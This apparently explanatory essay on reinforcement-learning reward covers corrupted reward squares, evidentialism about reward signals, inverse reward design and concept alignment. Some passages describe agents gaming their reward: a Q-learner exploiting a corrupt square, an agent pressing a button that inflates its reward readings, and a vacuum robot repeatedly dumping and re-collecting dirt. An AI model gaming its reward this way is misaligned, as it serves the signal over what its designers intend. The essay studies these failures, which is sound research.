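| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilising agent did better when there were more good squares, because it was less likely to draw the corrupt one. It never learned which square was corrupt, so its results varied widely from run to run.

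### Sugar and healthy food

The same idea may apply to people and animals. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is both the teaching signal and the target. De Font-Reaulx argues that no single thing in natural minds plays both roles. A teaching signal has to be simple enough to be innate, like a response to sweetness, but people also pursue knowledge, fairness and their children's happiness.

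One rival view, nativism, identifies reward with the innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. It fits temporal-difference learning well. But if those signals are also the objective, science and love are only means of getting more reward, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. People generally regard this behaviour as a disorder, and on reflection they can resist it.

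The other rival, the goal-based view, identifies reward with achieving whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture. This explains sophisticated motives but not how people acquire them. If people learn new goals, that learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. The goal of proving a conjecture also plays a very different role in the mind from a craving for calories.

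The case against nativism is less conclusive than it looks, because a nativist could reply, as Turner does about AI, that a signal can shape an agent's motives without becoming their aim. A nativist who says this accepts that the signal and the aim are separate, but doesn't have to accept that the signal is evidence of anything.

De Font-Reaulx defends evidentialism, the claim that reward signals are evidence of a hidden quantity, "basic value", much as light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance. In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step, and the agent receives only an observation o. The agent could use Bayes' rule to infer θ, or it could put o where the reward normally goes in the temporal-difference error.

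In a small environment, with a separate value estimate for each state, the estimates still converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average for every kind of step:

average of o, given s, a and s′ = u(s, a, s′)

If a meal has a basic value of 1 and the reward signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the signal averages 1 and the errors cancel out. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, argues that standard algorithms reach the same solutions as Bayesian ones when reward is only evidence of value.

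The guarantee fails when the signal is systematically wrong. Suppose basic value is healthy eating but the signal measures sugar, so that a doughnut has a basic value of −1 and produces a signal of +1. Each doughnut moves the agent's estimate closer to +1, so the agent needs another source of information to correct the error. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less.

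Basic value is hard to pin down. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in regulating motivation, and doesn't claim that anything in the world makes the mind's estimates accurate. Someone could organise their life around holiness even if holiness didn't exist. But we can call a signal misleading only if there is some fact about what the correct value is. Health provides that fact in the doughnut example, but it is unclear what would provide it for holiness.

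In an online comment, paul dfr suggests that doubting the reward signal has a practical advantage, because it gives an agent a reason to avoid irreversible actions. Suppose the agent thinks a permanent change has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting now is worth 2 on average. If learning the truth first would reduce its payoff by 1, and it would go ahead only if the change is good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average.

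### Whatever fills the slot

Steven Byrnes rejects both the view that reward is an agent's aim and the view that it is evidence of that aim. To him, a reward function is whatever function fills a particular slot in a reinforcement learning algorithm. How the trained agent relates to that function is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. The agent might maximise the reward, care about something else or be unaware that the reward exists. Byrnes cares about what code will do when run, and doesn't think human interpretations of it matter in themselves.

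The temporal-difference rule supports Byrnes, because it makes the same updates and the agent behaves the same way whether a programmer calls the incoming number a reward or an observation. If the agent finds a button that produces high readings, its estimate of the button's value goes up in either case. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent would not press such a button, because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own target. The argument holds only for an agent that can represent where the signal comes from and discount it, as a person discounts an optical illusion.

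In the inverse reward design algorithm, treating the reward function as evidence does change the code. The robot uses Alice's function and a description of her training environment to calculate a range of possible objectives, then plans with those instead of using her function directly. This answers Byrnes's question about what differs in practice, but only for agents built this way. Ordinary training on a grader's scores puts the scores directly into the update, so describing them as evidence gives the model no extra protection.

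### Confident and wrong

All of these methods need a model that connects the evidence to the objective, and the wrong model can lead to false beliefs even when the evidence is good. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is sometimes in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so on those days she goes to the restaurant.

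Suppose she visits the bakery once and the restaurant twice, and two observers assume that people go to the place they prefer 90% of the time. One observer thinks she knows about the unlocked building, so the two restaurant visits outweigh the bakery visit, and the odds are 9 to 1 that she prefers the restaurant. The other realises that she saw no way to the bakery on the two days she went to the restaurant, so this observer counts only the bakery visit and gets odds of 9 to 1 that she prefers the bakery. After 30 visits in the same proportions, the observers still disagree, each with odds of about 3.5 billion to 1.

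Rane and colleagues ran a similar test in three small mazes, with simulated people who had or hadn't noticed certain shortcuts. When the simulated person had missed a shortcut, a standard algorithm that inferred only rewards "confidently and incorrectly" inferred the wrong preference. An algorithm that also inferred what the person had noticed identified the right preference, even though the person reached the preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The 100 human participants who saw the same routes also considered what the simulated person might have missed. However, the successful algorithm had an advantage because the researchers had told it what kind of mistake to look for.

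A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human? (2019)* proves that the pair does better when the person teaches and the robot takes their behaviour literally than when the person just does the task and the robot interprets their behaviour as teaching. In the office-supplies example, a person who values a staple at 0.51 and makes one of each item gets a total of 51 with a literal robot. If the same person just makes two staples because they are worth more, a robot that expects teaching takes the staples as a strong hint, and the total is 46.9. A designer who is unsure how people will behave therefore takes less risk by building the literal robot.

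Inverse reward design assumes that people write rewards that work well at least in the settings where they meant to use them. The people in Booth and colleagues' study often wrote rewards that didn't. If a robot assumed that a skilled designer had written the reward that favoured drinking forever, it would infer that the designer wanted it to drink. A robot vacuum cleaner would make the same kind of mistake if its designer knew it could dump dirt but hadn't noticed that the reward favoured sucking up dirt and dumping it in turn. The robot would infer that she intended this behaviour.

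Lowering β makes the robot trust the designer less, but the robot still models mistakes as random, and many of the mistakes in that study came from one habit, scoring states by rank. A robot whose model included this habit could correct for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors and studies with real designers as future work. They also note that their method can't work well unless the robot considers the true objective, or something close to it, as a possibility.

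An agent that is sure of the wrong objective no longer sees enough reason to check before acting. In the example of the irreversible change, suppose a faulty model of its designer has raised the agent's confidence that the change is good from 60% to 99%. Acting at once now seems worth 9.8 and checking first only 8.9, so the agent makes the change without checking.
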